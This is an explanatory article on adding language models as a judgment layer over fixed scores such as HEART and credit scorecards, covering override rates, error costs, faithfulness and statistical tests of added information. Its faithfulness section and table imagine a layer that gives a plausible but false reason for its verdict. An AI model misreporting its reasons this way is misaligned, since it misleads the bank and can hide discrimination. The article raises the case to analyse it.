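# Language models layered over rule-based scores: added judgment or rationalization?

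## The layered system and the two questions about it

A layered decision system combines a fixed score, such as a credit scorecard, a clinical risk score or a statistical forecast, with a large language model. The score, called the baseline, comes from a rule or fitted formula that always gives the same output for the same input. The language model, called the layer, reads the score alongside less structured material, such as a doctor's note or a loan file, and comments on the result or changes it. Developers add the layer hoping it will pick up information the formula can't use. It may instead change decisions without improving them and give a convincing reason for each, and the two outcomes can look much alike from the outside.

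### The baseline

Emergency doctors use the HEART score for patients with chest pain. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, the electrocardiogram, age, risk factors such as smoking, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, and 7 or more high. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) points out that the category, not the exact score, is usually what matters to the doctor. A 58-year-old man with a moderately suspicious history (1 point), a normal electrocardiogram (0), 1 point for his age, 1 for high blood pressure and 0 for a normal troponin scores 3, which is low risk. One more point would make him moderate risk.

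Credit scorecards use the same arithmetic with more items. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US deposit insurer, describes how they are built. Analysts start from a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and look for characteristics that separate good from bad. They then assign points to each possible answer on the application or credit report. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 75 points for having no late payments, 50 for owning her home, 45 for five years with one employer and 20 for using most of her available credit. Her total is 190, so a bank that requires at least 200 turns her down.

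That threshold, the cutoff, is as much a part of the baseline as the points are. A score alone does little more than rank people. To turn it into a decision, the bank sets a cutoff based on how much extra loss it will accept for extra business. Two banks with the same scorecard but different cutoffs therefore have different baselines.

The definition allows the formula to be complex. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, built a system for children with suspected appendicitis around XGBoost, a method that fits many small decision trees to past cases and adds up their outputs. A doctor couldn't calculate the result by hand, but once trained, the classifier always gives the same risk for the same temperature, white-cell count and ultrasound findings. That makes it a baseline, as HEART is, though retraining it produces a new one. A language model that gives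 its own diagnosis is less consistent. When Bateni and Abdolali reordered the sentences in their case notes without changing the facts, the models that diagnosed directly performed markedly worse.

### Four ways to attach a language model

In its most limited role, the language model extracts the values a formula needs from a clinical note, and ordinary code calculates the score. Vera Zúñiga tested this on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases with six clinical calculators, including HEART. The model marked each finding as present, absent or unknown and had to support every claim with an exact quotation. Code rejected any claim whose quotation did not appear in the note. It then worked out which risk categories were still possible and, if there was more than one, queried a simulated clinician. The system chose the right category in 99.4% of cases. A version that treated every unmentioned finding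 as normal was right in 91.2%, and it placed 8.5% of patients in a lower-risk category than the true one.

Extraction alone can change a result. If a patient has two HEART points on record and no troponin value, the true total could be 2, 3 or 4, and entering "normal" for troponin classifies the patient as low risk without anyone having decided that. This is a factual mistake or a bad convention for handling gaps, and the rules still ran as written. A model that only extracts supplies the baseline's inputs and never receives its output. Extraction can still involve some judgment because a few inputs are matters of opinion, such as how suspicious the patient's history is, though HEART caps the effect of that one at two points.

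A language model can also explain the result. In Bateni and Abdolali's system, the language model is used again after XGBoost has produced a risk figure. It writes a report for the clinician with the extracted findings and phrases such as "High risk: consider surgical consultation". The report does not change the figure. It may well sway the clinician if it is persuasive, but the judgment is then the clinician's.

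Only the remaining two arrangements let the model's judgment affect the decision. In the first, the model adjusts the score. For example, it receives a score of 190, reads a letter confirming a large pay rise and returns 205, and the bank applies its usual cutoff of 200. In the second, the model overrules the decision, returning "approve" where the scorecard returned "decline", without producing a new score.

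Card lenders already have an obvious place for such a layer. According to *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, most large card operations automatically approve high scores and reject low ones, and send borderline applications to human underwriters. A bank could have a language model review those borderline applications. The baseline would still be the outcome under the cutoff alone, since without it nobody can tell what the review changed.

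An override is a final decision that differs from the one the baseline alone would have produced. Raising the applicant's score from 190 to 205 is an override, but raising it to 197 is not, because she fails either way. Lenders call it a high-side override when they decline an applicant whose score is above the cutoff, and a low-side override when they accept one whose score is below it. The override rate is the share of all cases in which the final decision differs from the baseline's.

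In medicine, the corresponding moves are escalating, which puts a patient in a higher-risk category than the score does, and de-escalating, which puts the patient in a lower one. These are easy to confuse with the credit terms because a high credit score indicates low risk, while a high HEART score indicates high risk. The medical counterpart of a high-side override, the cautious kind, is therefore escalating a patient whose score was low. De-escalation also differs from under-triage, the error that Vera Zúñiga counted, which means putting a patient in a lower category than the correct one, whatever the score was. A doctor who de-escalates a patient with a misleadingly high score has therefore not under-triaged that patient.

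The FDIC describes overriding a cutoff as introducing information that the scoring system does not consider. This description is charitable, because a reviewer can also depart from a score based on information the score already includes, or on no information at all.

### Better decisions and true reasons

The layered system raises two separate questions, which need separate evidence. The first is whether adding the language model improves the decisions. The second is whether the reasons the model gives are the ones that determined its output.

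Answering the first question requires comparing outcomes under the layer with outcomes under the baseline over many cases. If a bank lends to a hundred people who each have a one-in-five chance of default, it should expect eighty to repay, so a single repaid loan is almost no evidence about the quality of the override behind it. The second question is about faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what influenced the verdict. A plausible reason is a rationalization if something else determined the verdict. Investigators can study faithfulness before any outcome is known by changing the model's input and checking whether the verdict changes accordingly.

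All four combinations can occur.

| | The stated reason moved the verdict | Something else moved the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The overrides improve decisions | The layer declines applicants whose employer has just announced a closure, gives the closure as its reason, and saves the bank real losses. | The layer declines the same applicants because of the closure but writes that their debts are too high. |
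| The overrides do not improve decisions | The layer approves low scorers because of a warm cover letter and reports as much, and they default as often as the score predicted. | The layer approves the same low scorers because of the letter but writes that their steady employment outweighs the score. |

A layer that spots closures but writes about debts can mislead a bank even while saving it money, because banks act on reasons. According to the OCC, banks typically track how overrides perform by reason, and may change their underwriting criteria or cutoff based on the results. A bank that believed this layer would tighten its debt limits and learn nothing about closures. The OCC also warns that excessive overriding may indicate illegal discrimination, which fluent false reasons would make harder to find. In the cover letter case, the layer's candor at least lets the bank see what to remove,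 although the loans are no better.

Where the language model only explains decisions, the first question does not apply, because the model has changed no decision. The second is unusually easy to check on a simple scorecard. The rejected applicant's 190 points are all on record, so an explanation that attributes her rejection to her job history is clearly wrong. She earned 45 points for five years with one employer and only 20 for her heavy use of credit.

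### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists studied human versions of this problem long before language models existed. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts mentally, while in statistical, or actuarial, prediction a formula or table combines them. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the book's tally of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria are. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Nearly all the studies concerned success in school or training, return to crime, or recovery from serious mental illness.

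In one of them, by Theodore Sarbin, a clerk predicted the first-quarter grades of 162 freshmen by putting two numbers, high-school rank and a college aptitude score, into an equation. Counselors, four out of five of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus an interview, personality and interest inventories, more test scores and an eight-page form. The clerk's predictions correlated .45 with actual grades for the men and .70 for the women, while the counselors' correlated .35 and .69. The difference was not statistically significant, but the extra information had not made the counselors' predictions more accurate than the clerk's.

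A study by Melton came closer still to a layered system. Fourteen counselors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the three who beat it did not do so by a significant margin. Counselors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the equation alone, a result of borderline significance. Yet the poor predictors did as well as the good ones once they could use the actuarial table. The score therefore helped the weaker counselors, but the counselors' judgment did not improve on the score. Testing only whether reviewers do better with the score than without it would reveal the benefit to the reviewers but not their failure to improve on the score.

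Meehl also reviewed a study that favors the extraction design. Skilled case readers rated specific factors in interview records, and a crude formula built on their ratings correlated .52 with the later outcome in a fresh sample of 47 cases. The same readers' overall predictions had no validity, so they could not combine the useful information they had extracted.

Meehl listed the weaknesses of this early evidence. He knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Some of the equations had weights tuned on the same cases they then predicted, which overstated their accuracy, while other formulas used guessed weights, which understated it. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published a larger test, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which pooled studies of human health and behavior, 136 of them by Meehl's count. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did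 substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Meehl put the clinicians' share lower, at no more than 5%, in a new preface to the 1996 paperback of his book (also listed in the University of Minnesota's *Published Books*). On either figure, many of the comparisons were close to ties, so the advantage of mechanical methods is steady but not overwhelming.

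Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override the formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight. If we then learn that he has just broken his leg, we should discard that estimate. Broken legs were too rare in the past data for the formula to include them, and the effect of one is large and well understood enough to outweigh the professor's habits. A broken-leg case needs both properties. If a fact is common, it belongs in the formula, where analysts can estimate its weight. The OCC accordingly treats overrides as a hint that the scorecard may lack something important. If a fact is rare but only mildly informative, the formula's answer should stand.

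A wrong input is a different problem. The FDIC notes that some lenders do not report credit limits, and that a scoring model may then use the borrower's highest past balance instead, which makes her appear to be using more of her credit than she is. If the applicant with 190 points lost points this way, the bank can enter the right limit and rerun the scorecard without anyone having to exercise judgment.

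People see too many broken-leg exceptions. Almost every file contains something unusual, and a vivid detail about one person holds attention better than a percentage about a thousand. Often the score already includes the detail. A reviewer who marks an applicant down for late payments that have already lowered her score is counting them twice. Melton's counselors, who had just interviewed the students, overestimated their grades as a group, so the counselors' departures from the equation were not scattered, well-chosen exceptions. A language model can produce a reason to depart from the score for any file, so it also risks making too many exceptions.

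An invented example shows how quickly this cancels the benefit. Suppose that out of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, 10 are true broken legs that the formula gets wrong, and the formula is right in 80% of the other 990, for 792 correct answers. A reviewer catches all 10 but also sees a broken leg in one out of ten ordinary cases, and so reverses the formula 99 more times. About 79 of those reversals spoil a right answer and about 20 repair a wrong one, so the total drops from 792 to 743. To break even, the reviewer could raise only about 17 false alarms in the 1,000 predictions.

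## Override rates and the value of overrides

The reviewer who saw too many exceptions to the formula reversed it 109 times, and about 30 of those reversals were right. Any evaluation of a layer starts with how often it overrides the score and how often those overrides are right. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the evaluation also needs to account for how much worse it is.

### From override rate to accuracy

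The override rate is the share of all cases in which the language model overrides the rule-based score. A bank or hospital can compute it on the first day because it requires no outcome data, but can't tell from the rate alone whether the overrides help.

An override is right if it replaces a wrong decision with a right one, for example if a bank approves someone the score would have declined and she repays. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call this a rescue and the opposite, replacing a right decision with a wrong one, a regression. The change in accuracy equals the override rate times the difference between the share of overrides that are rescues and the share that are regressions.

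In a yes-or-no decision exactly one answer is right, so every override is either a rescue or a regression. If a share q of the overrides are right, the remaining 1 − q are wrong, and the difference is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. Therefore:

accuracy gain = override rate × (2q − 1)

For the broken-leg reviewer, the override rate was 10.9% and q about 27%, which gives 0.109 × (−0.45), a loss of 4.9 points.

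Overrides raise accuracy if more than half of them are right. This is hard when the baseline is good. If a formula is right in 90% of cases, random overrides will be right only 10% of the time. To break even, half of a layer's overrides must correct the formula's mistakes, which is five times the chance rate. The override rate also limits the gain, since a layer that overrides 2% of cases can add at most two percentage points of accuracy, even if every override is right.

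With more than two possible answers, an override can also swap one wrong answer for another, so the 2q − 1 shortcut fails. Ma and Zhang studied such a case, using 150 competition mathematics questions and three open models. Their baseline was the most common answer among 16 attempts. In one arrangement, the model wrote eight programs to solve the question, and their answer replaced the baseline's if enough of them agreed on it. Requiring five to agree corrected 2.81 wrong answers and spoiled 0.67 right ones per 100 cases. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and spoiled none. The accuracy gains were similar, at 2.15 and 2.59 points.

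Stricter rules did not always produce better overrides. When a more accurate model supplied the eight second opinions, the share of overrides that were rescues fell from 84% when seven agreed to 54% when all eight did, although the unanimous overrides involved only five different questions. Ma and Zhang also compared each combination with the stronger model alone, and none clearly beat it. The same comparison is useful for a layered system, because if the language model does better without the score, beating the score does not justify keeping both.

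The share of overrides that are correct can also vary within one system. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with a simple voting baseline on 19 datasets, including ones on credit risk and diabetes. For each new case, the baseline took a vote among the eight most similar past cases, with closer cases counting for more. The models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, saw the same eight cases but not the result of the vote. When the most common label had only four of the eight cases, three of the models beat the vote, the best by 3.6 points. When it had five, six or seven, harmful departures from the vote outnumbered helpful ones for every model. Overall, the best model reached 85.3% accuracy and the vote 85.5%. The models were small and made separate predictions rather than overriding the vote, but the pattern favors letting a model override a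 baseline only where the baseline is nearly undecided.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but a lender usually loses much more on a loan that defaults than on a good customer it turns away.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 100 of them would default. The score declines 200 applicants, of whom 60 would default and 140 would repay. It approves the other 800, of whom 40 will default. Each approved defaulter costs the bank 5 units, and each declined good applicant costs it 1. The baseline cost is therefore 40 × 5 + 140 × 1 = 340 units. A language model then reviews every file and overrides 100 of the score's decisions.

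| | Overrides | Would default | Would repay | Share right | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-side (score declines, model approves) | 60 | 12 | 48 | 80% | 60 − 48 = +12 |
| High-side (score approves, model declines) | 40 | 8 | 32 | 20% | 32 − 40 = −8 |
| Both | 100 | 20 | 80 | 56% | +4 |

The override rate is 10% and q is 56%, so accuracy rises by 0.10 × 0.12, or 1.2 points, from 82.0% to 83.2%. The cost also rises, from 340 to 344, because the bank turns away 16 fewer good applicants but accepts 4 more defaulters, whose losses outweigh the savings. The net value of a set of overrides is the baseline's cost minus the cost after the overrides, so here it is 340 − 344 = −4.

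The model did show some skill in choosing which decisions to reverse. If the bank had picked 60 declined and 40 approved applicants at random and reversed their decisions, it would have accepted 18 defaulters the score had declined and caught only 2 the score had approved, raising the cost by 76 units. The model's overrides cost 72 units less than random ones but 4 units more than leaving the score's decisions unchanged. Beating chance is therefore too weak a test, and a stricter one would compare the model's overrides with moving the score's own cutoff.

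To find which overrides were harmful, consider an applicant who will default with probability p. Approving her costs 5p on average, and declining her costs 1 − p. These are equal when p is one in six, about 16.7%, so the bank should approve applicants below that rate and decline those above it. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule: act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of the two error costs. Here the event is default, the action is declining, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 5).

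At these costs, approvals need to be right five times in six to break even, while declines need to be right only once in six. In the low-side overrides, the model approved 60 applicants, of whom 20% defaulted, so the bank lost money even though 80% of the approvals were right. In the high-side overrides, the model declined 40 applicants who would also have defaulted at a rate of 20%, so the bank saved money even though 80% of the declines were wrong. If the bank had kept only the declines, its cost would have fallen to 332. Evaluators should report the share right separately for each side, because the combined figure of 56% doesn't show this difference.

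The result also depends on how much a default costs relative to a lost customer, which neither the score nor the model determines. The overrides lead to 4 more accepted defaulters and 16 fewer wrongful declines, so they break even if a default costs four times as much as a lost customer. If a default costs three times as much, the overrides would save the cost of 4 lost customers. If it costs ten times as much, they would add the cost of 24.

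A real bank couldn't settle the question with a sample this small. With 12 defaults in 60 loans, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 12% to 32%, which includes one in six. The bank also wouldn't see whether the 40 declined applicants would have defaulted, because they never received loans.

In money-laundering detection, following a language model might be worthwhile even when it is wrong in most of its disagreements with a conventional classifier. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compares such a classifier with language models that judged the same transfers independently. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, disagreed with the classifier, the model was right on 433 transfers and the classifier on 2,123. A bank that always sided with the model would be right in 17% of these disagreements. But 410 of the 433 transfers were illicit, compared with 59 of the 2,123.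 Siding with the model would therefore catch 351 more illicit transfers and raise 2,041 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing an illicit transfer is more than about six times as bad as raising a false alarm. The counts are unweighted and come from a downsampled benchmark, so this break-even ratio does not carry over to a bank's full traffic.

### A high override rate in literature screening

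Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) report override rates above 50% in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* and regard them as a good sign. They studied the first stage of a systematic review, when researchers read titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. They used eight reviews of drug classes with a total of 6,932 papers, of which the original reviewers had included 369, about 5%.

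A classifier trained on other papers from the same review labeled each paper INCLUDE, EXCLUDE or, if its probabilities for the two were less than 15 points apart, MAYBE. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini then made its own decision to include or exclude the paper, with no MAYBE option. The 600 runs covered five ways of showing the model the label, each repeated with three random seeds and five splits of the data.

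| What the model saw besides title and abstract | Recall | F1 | Work saved | Disagreed with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.47 | not reported |
| Label and scores for every paper | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 55.0% |
| Label alone for every paper | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 53.8% |
| Label and scores for MAYBE papers only | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.47 | not reported |
| Two-pass: label and scores only after a hesitant first answer | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 52.5% |

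F1 combines recall, the share of relevant papers the model included, with precision, the share of included papers that were relevant. Work saved is the share of papers a reviewer could skip while still finding 95% of the relevant ones, compared with reading in random order. Full label information produced small but statistically significant gains in F1 and work saved. The paper recommends showing the label only for MAYBE papers because this adds 5% to the token cost instead of 28%, although the results of doing so did not differ significantly from those with no label.

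In their view, the high rate of disagreement is desirable because it means the model treats the label as one input among many. The two-pass results make this doubtful. In that condition, the model saw the label for only 22% of papers on average, those where it had hedged or reported less than high confidence. When asked to reconsider these papers with the label, it changed none of its decisions. All its final decisions were therefore made without the label, yet they disagreed with 52.5% of the labels. Showing the label for every paper moved the rate to 53.8% or 55.0%, whereas disagreement should have fallen if the label had sometimes brought the model's decisions into line with it. Changes in opposite directions may have canceled out, and the gains in F1 suggest that the scores did alter some decisions. But because the rate was nearly as high without the label, it is poor evidence of how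 the model weighs a label.

The finding that no decision changed also has problems. If nothing changed, the two-pass results should match those of the model that was not shown the label, yet F1 was 0.22 in one and 0.20 in the other. Token use averaged 323 and 324 per paper, even though a fifth of the papers should have needed a second, longer prompt. The authors' cache, which stored responses by paper, condition, label and model, may explain this. If both passes used the same entry, the program would have returned the first answer again without querying the model. The authors do not say whether this could happen. If it did, their conclusion that models can't usefully reconsider hesitant decisions would lose its support, but the 52.5% would still come from decisions made without the label.

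A simpler explanation of the high rate is that the model included far too many papers. The published precision and recall imply that, with full label information, it included roughly 57% of papers on average across the eight reviews. For the review of ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, the prompt gave the number of relevant papers (41 out of 2,544), but the model still included about 1,560. Choosing 57% of papers at random would result in disagreement with 43% to 57% of any set of include-or-exclude labels.

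Differences between the reviews also fit this explanation. With full information, disagreement was highest for anti-inflammatory painkillers (70.8%), where the model included about 83% of papers, and lowest for ADHD drugs (34.8%), where it included about 15%. The authors suggest that the model overrides more when the abstracts allow a confident decision, but their measure of hesitation contradicts this. The model was hesitant most often on the painkillers (32.7% of papers) and least often on the ADHD drugs (6.5%). Including papers freely can be sensible, since missing a relevant study may do more harm than reading an extra abstract. But it is a choice of threshold, and does not show that the model considered the classifier's output and judged it wrong.

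The MAYBE labels may also inflate the override rate. The authors count any decision that disagrees with the label as an override, and the model could not answer MAYBE, the label on 14.5% of papers. They left one condition out of their override table because its labels were always MAYBE and could never match. This suggests that they counted MAYBE papers as overrides in the other conditions, though they do not say so. If they did, about 14.5 of the 55.0 percentage points were automatic, and the model disagreed with about 47% of the definite labels. The figure is 46% when the model saw the label alone and 44% in the two-pass condition. These corrections are approximate because the MAYBE share was calculated across all papers, while the override rates may be averages across reviews.

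Rahgozar and Mortezaagha had the correct answer for every paper, so they could have counted how many overrides were right and how many were wrong, but they don't report this. A rate of 55% could come from a layer that corrects many of the classifier's mistakes or from one that mostly adds new ones.

### Whether models respond to the cost of errors

If defaults become more expensive, a layer given this information should approve fewer of the applicants the score declines. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on a choice with the same structure. A model could answer an exam question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt, up to 100. A low-side override in the lending example matches the case where the penalty is 5, because approving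 a declined applicant gains 1 if she repays and loses 5 if she defaults, while leaving the decision alone changes nothing. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least five in six, and at a penalty of 100 the chance must be at least about 99%.

The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is correct because a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be true. But the models failed to act on that confidence when deciding whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time at penalties of 10 or more. Adding an instruction to use that confidence in the decision made almost no difference.

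Wang and colleagues then discarded the models' choices and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. On the same questions and penalties, all ten models scored higher. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for abstaining every time, because they were badly overconfident on these questions and changing the threshold doesn't correct the probabilities.

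Some older open models also failed in a medical setting. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four of them to classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts, which came in three wordings, varied the stated costs of missing a patient and of raising a false alarm. A higher cost for a miss should push the answers toward "high", and a higher cost for a false alarm should push them toward "low". Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording showed both effects: the two larger models with the original wording. Both models failed when the researchers paraphrased it.

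Newer models have done much better at emergency triage. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,248 versions of clinical cases written by physicians. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The second query stated how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad. From the two sets of answers, they inferred the ratio that best explained each model's recommendations. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the stated ratio required. GPT-5-mini followed the ratio well when it reasoned first but barely responded to it otherwise.

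GPT-5-mini also took part in the exam study, so the age of the models can't explain the whole difference. The type of task may also matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. Abstaining on an exam question goes against that tendency, but sending a patient home doesn't, because it is as complete a recommendation as sending her to hospital. Lending resembles triage here, since approving and declining a loan are both complete answers. Neither study gave the model a baseline decision that it could overrule, so neither tested whether stated costs change a model's readiness to override.

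Small models, which a bank might run on its own machines to keep customer data private, need more care. Yamin and colleagues' study of coherent decision-making covered six of them, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the models had to give a probability and a decision without working through the problem, a quarter to a half of the decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Stating the costs also shifted the probabilities, even though the evidence had not changed. Writing out the calculation first reduced the contradictions to 5–8% for three of the models, but the other three still erred on at least 15% of decisions.

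A model that isn't told the cost of each kind of error will usually decide anyway, and its decisions then imply a cost ratio that nobody chose. In the triage study, this implied ratio varied widely between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A bank can avoid the problem by having the model return only a probability of default and applying the threshold in ordinary code. Stated probabilities are often inaccurate, so Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the lowest cost on a sample of locally reviewed cases. The bank can then change its policy by changing one number. If a default cost three times as much as a lost customer instead of five times, the break-even default rate would rise from one in six to one in four, and the 60 approvals that lost the bank money in the lending example would become profitable.

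## New information or a moved cutoff

A layer that approves 60 applicants the score declined may have found 60 unusually good risks, or it may just be more lenient than the bank's cutoff. The bank could be more lenient without a language model by lowering that cutoff. The layer is worth adding if it separates good risks from bad ones better than the score does alone.

### Added information

The layer's verdict, L, adds information about the outcome, Y, if it helps predict Y when the score, S, is already known. Among applicants who scored 190, for example, the verdict adds information if those the layer would approve default less often than those it would decline, but not if both groups default equally often, however sensible the layer's reasons sound. In statistical terms, L adds no information if Y and L are independent given S. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive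 markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) uses the same definition to judge whether a new blood marker improves on the predictors doctors already have.

The usual test is a logistic regression:

log odds of default = a + b × (log odds implied by S) + c × L

Here L is 1 if the layer would decline the applicant and 0 if it would approve. If the layer adds nothing, c should be zero. The evaluator checks whether c differs from zero by more than chance would explain, using held-out cases that nobody used to fit the score or tune the prompt. The evaluator then fits the equation with and without L on some of these cases and compares the log loss on the rest. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual outcome, so lower is better.

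Suppose 200 applicants all have a score that implies a 20% default rate, and 40 of them default. The layer would decline 50 of the 200. Of those 50, 20 default (40%), compared with 20 of the other 150 (13%). Then c is about 1.47, and using L lowers the log loss from 0.500 to 0.463. If 10 of the 50 and 30 of the other 150 had defaulted, both rates would be 20%, c would be zero, and using L would not change the log loss.

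The test can give a false positive if the layer has seen the score. The layer's verdict may be little more than a cutoff, such as "decline below 195". If the equation assumes a straight-line relationship between score and default but the true one is curved, adding that cutoff can improve the fit even though it contains no information beyond the score. Comparing applicants within narrow score bands avoids this.

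Many researchers compare AUCs instead. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In simulations with 500 patients, Vickers and colleagues found that the standard test for a difference in AUC often missed useful markers. In one setup, the regression detected the marker in 90.5% of runs and the AUC test in 35.9%. In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) replied that the simulations misused the AUC test. Vickers and colleagues had already suspected that the problem came from computing the AUCs on the same data used to fit the models. On either view, an evaluator can test c once and use the AUC on new cases to describe the size of the improvement.

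### Less accurate but still informative

A reviewer can add information while being less accurate than the score. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The Glasgow-Blatchford score rates such patients from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including blood pressure and hemoglobin. The researchers counted a hospital admission as right if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back within that time.

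Physicians admitted 86% of the patients and were right in 55% of cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60% of cases and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the physicians. If the hospital looked only at accuracy, it might conclude that the physicians' judgment was worthless.

The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and calculated the effect of swapping their admission decisions. In 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have added errors, 2 would have removed them, and the rest would have made no difference. Physicians could therefore distinguish between some patients who matched on all nine facts, perhaps by asking about blood thinners, which the score doesn't include. But they also admitted many patients who didn't need it, which lowered their accuracy more than the extra information raised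 it.

The information a layer adds therefore limits how much it can contribute. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss when someone uses it optimally, and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies a similar measure to what a signal adds beyond decisions already made. A bank whose layer passes the regression test still has to combine the verdict with the score in a way that captures this value.

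Forecasts of events traded on prediction markets show that whether a language model adds information to a score varies between systems. Here the score is the market price, and accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a language-model system had a Brier score of 0.126 on heavily traded markets, compared with 0.111 for the price. A regression on both still gave the model a third of the weight (95% interval 12% to 47%), and the blend's Brier score was 0.106, better than either alone.

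*ForecastGym* (2026) reports the opposite for the average forecast of four models. The market's Brier score was 0.176 and the models' was 0.219, while blends with 20% and 50% weight on the models scored 0.179 and 0.189. Because the Brier score of such a blend is a quadratic function of the weight, these figures show that no positive weight on the models would have beaten the market.

### Why recall and F1 can't show it

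A bank that declines every applicant catches every defaulter, for a recall of 100%, so a layer can raise recall just by being stricter.

F1 can stay the same when the bank's costs change. In the 1,000-applicant example, the score declines 200 people, including 60 of the 100 who would default, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Adding only the model's 60 approvals raises the bank's costs and adding only its 40 declines lowers them, but F1 stays at 0.40 in both cases. Declining an extra group raises F1 when the group's default rate is above half the current F1, which is 20% here, and both groups default at exactly that rate. The effect on the bank's costs depends instead on its break-even default rate of one in six, which isn't part of the F1 calculation.

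*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) checked 32 performance measures for two desirable properties: the measure gives its best expected result when the model uses the true probabilities, and it is either purely statistical or weighs the consequences of errors properly. F1 was the only measure with neither property. In a lending example from *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026), a language model shown a classifier's probabilities of loan default had better recall and F1 than the classifier, but feeding a language model's output into the classifier brought no improvement.

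### The argument that a layer cannot help

Under two assumptions, a layer can't add anything, however capable the model is. Write X for the inputs to the score.

1. The score equals the true probability of the outcome given its inputs, so S = P(Y = 1 | X).
2. The layer's verdict depends only on X and on chance, such as the random sampling of words, that has nothing to do with the outcome.
3. Someone who knows X therefore learns nothing more about Y from the verdict: P(Y = 1 | X, L) = P(Y = 1 | X).
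4. By the first assumption, that probability is S.
5. Among applicants with the same score, those the layer approves and those it declines therefore default at the same rate, and L adds nothing.

Overriding a correctly placed cutoff therefore can't lower the expected cost. If an applicant's true default probability is 25% and the break-even rate is one in six, the bank should decline her whatever the layer outputs. The logic is sound, so anyone arguing for a layer has to reject one of the assumptions.

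The argument assumes a perfect score, which is a very demanding assumption. The score must have what Van Calster and his coauthors call strong calibration, meaning that it is right for every combination of inputs. Ordinary calibration, where 20% of the applicants rated at 20% default, is not enough. If 10% of all applicants default, a score that rates every applicant at 10% is calibrated in the ordinary sense but useless for choosing between them.

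A language model can improve on a score using only the facts the score already had, because real scores can be coarse, outdated or badly fitted. HEART, for example, puts patients with 0 points and patients with 3 in the same low-risk category. A credit scorecard may be outdated because analysts fitted it before a recession, or badly fitted because they had too few defaults.

But in that case the bank can also refit the score, which is cheaper to run and easier to check than the layer. To find out which remedy it needs, the bank can rerun the regression, replacing the score with all its inputs in a flexible enough form. If c falls to zero, the score is using its inputs badly, but if c remains clearly different from zero, the layer is probably using information outside those inputs.

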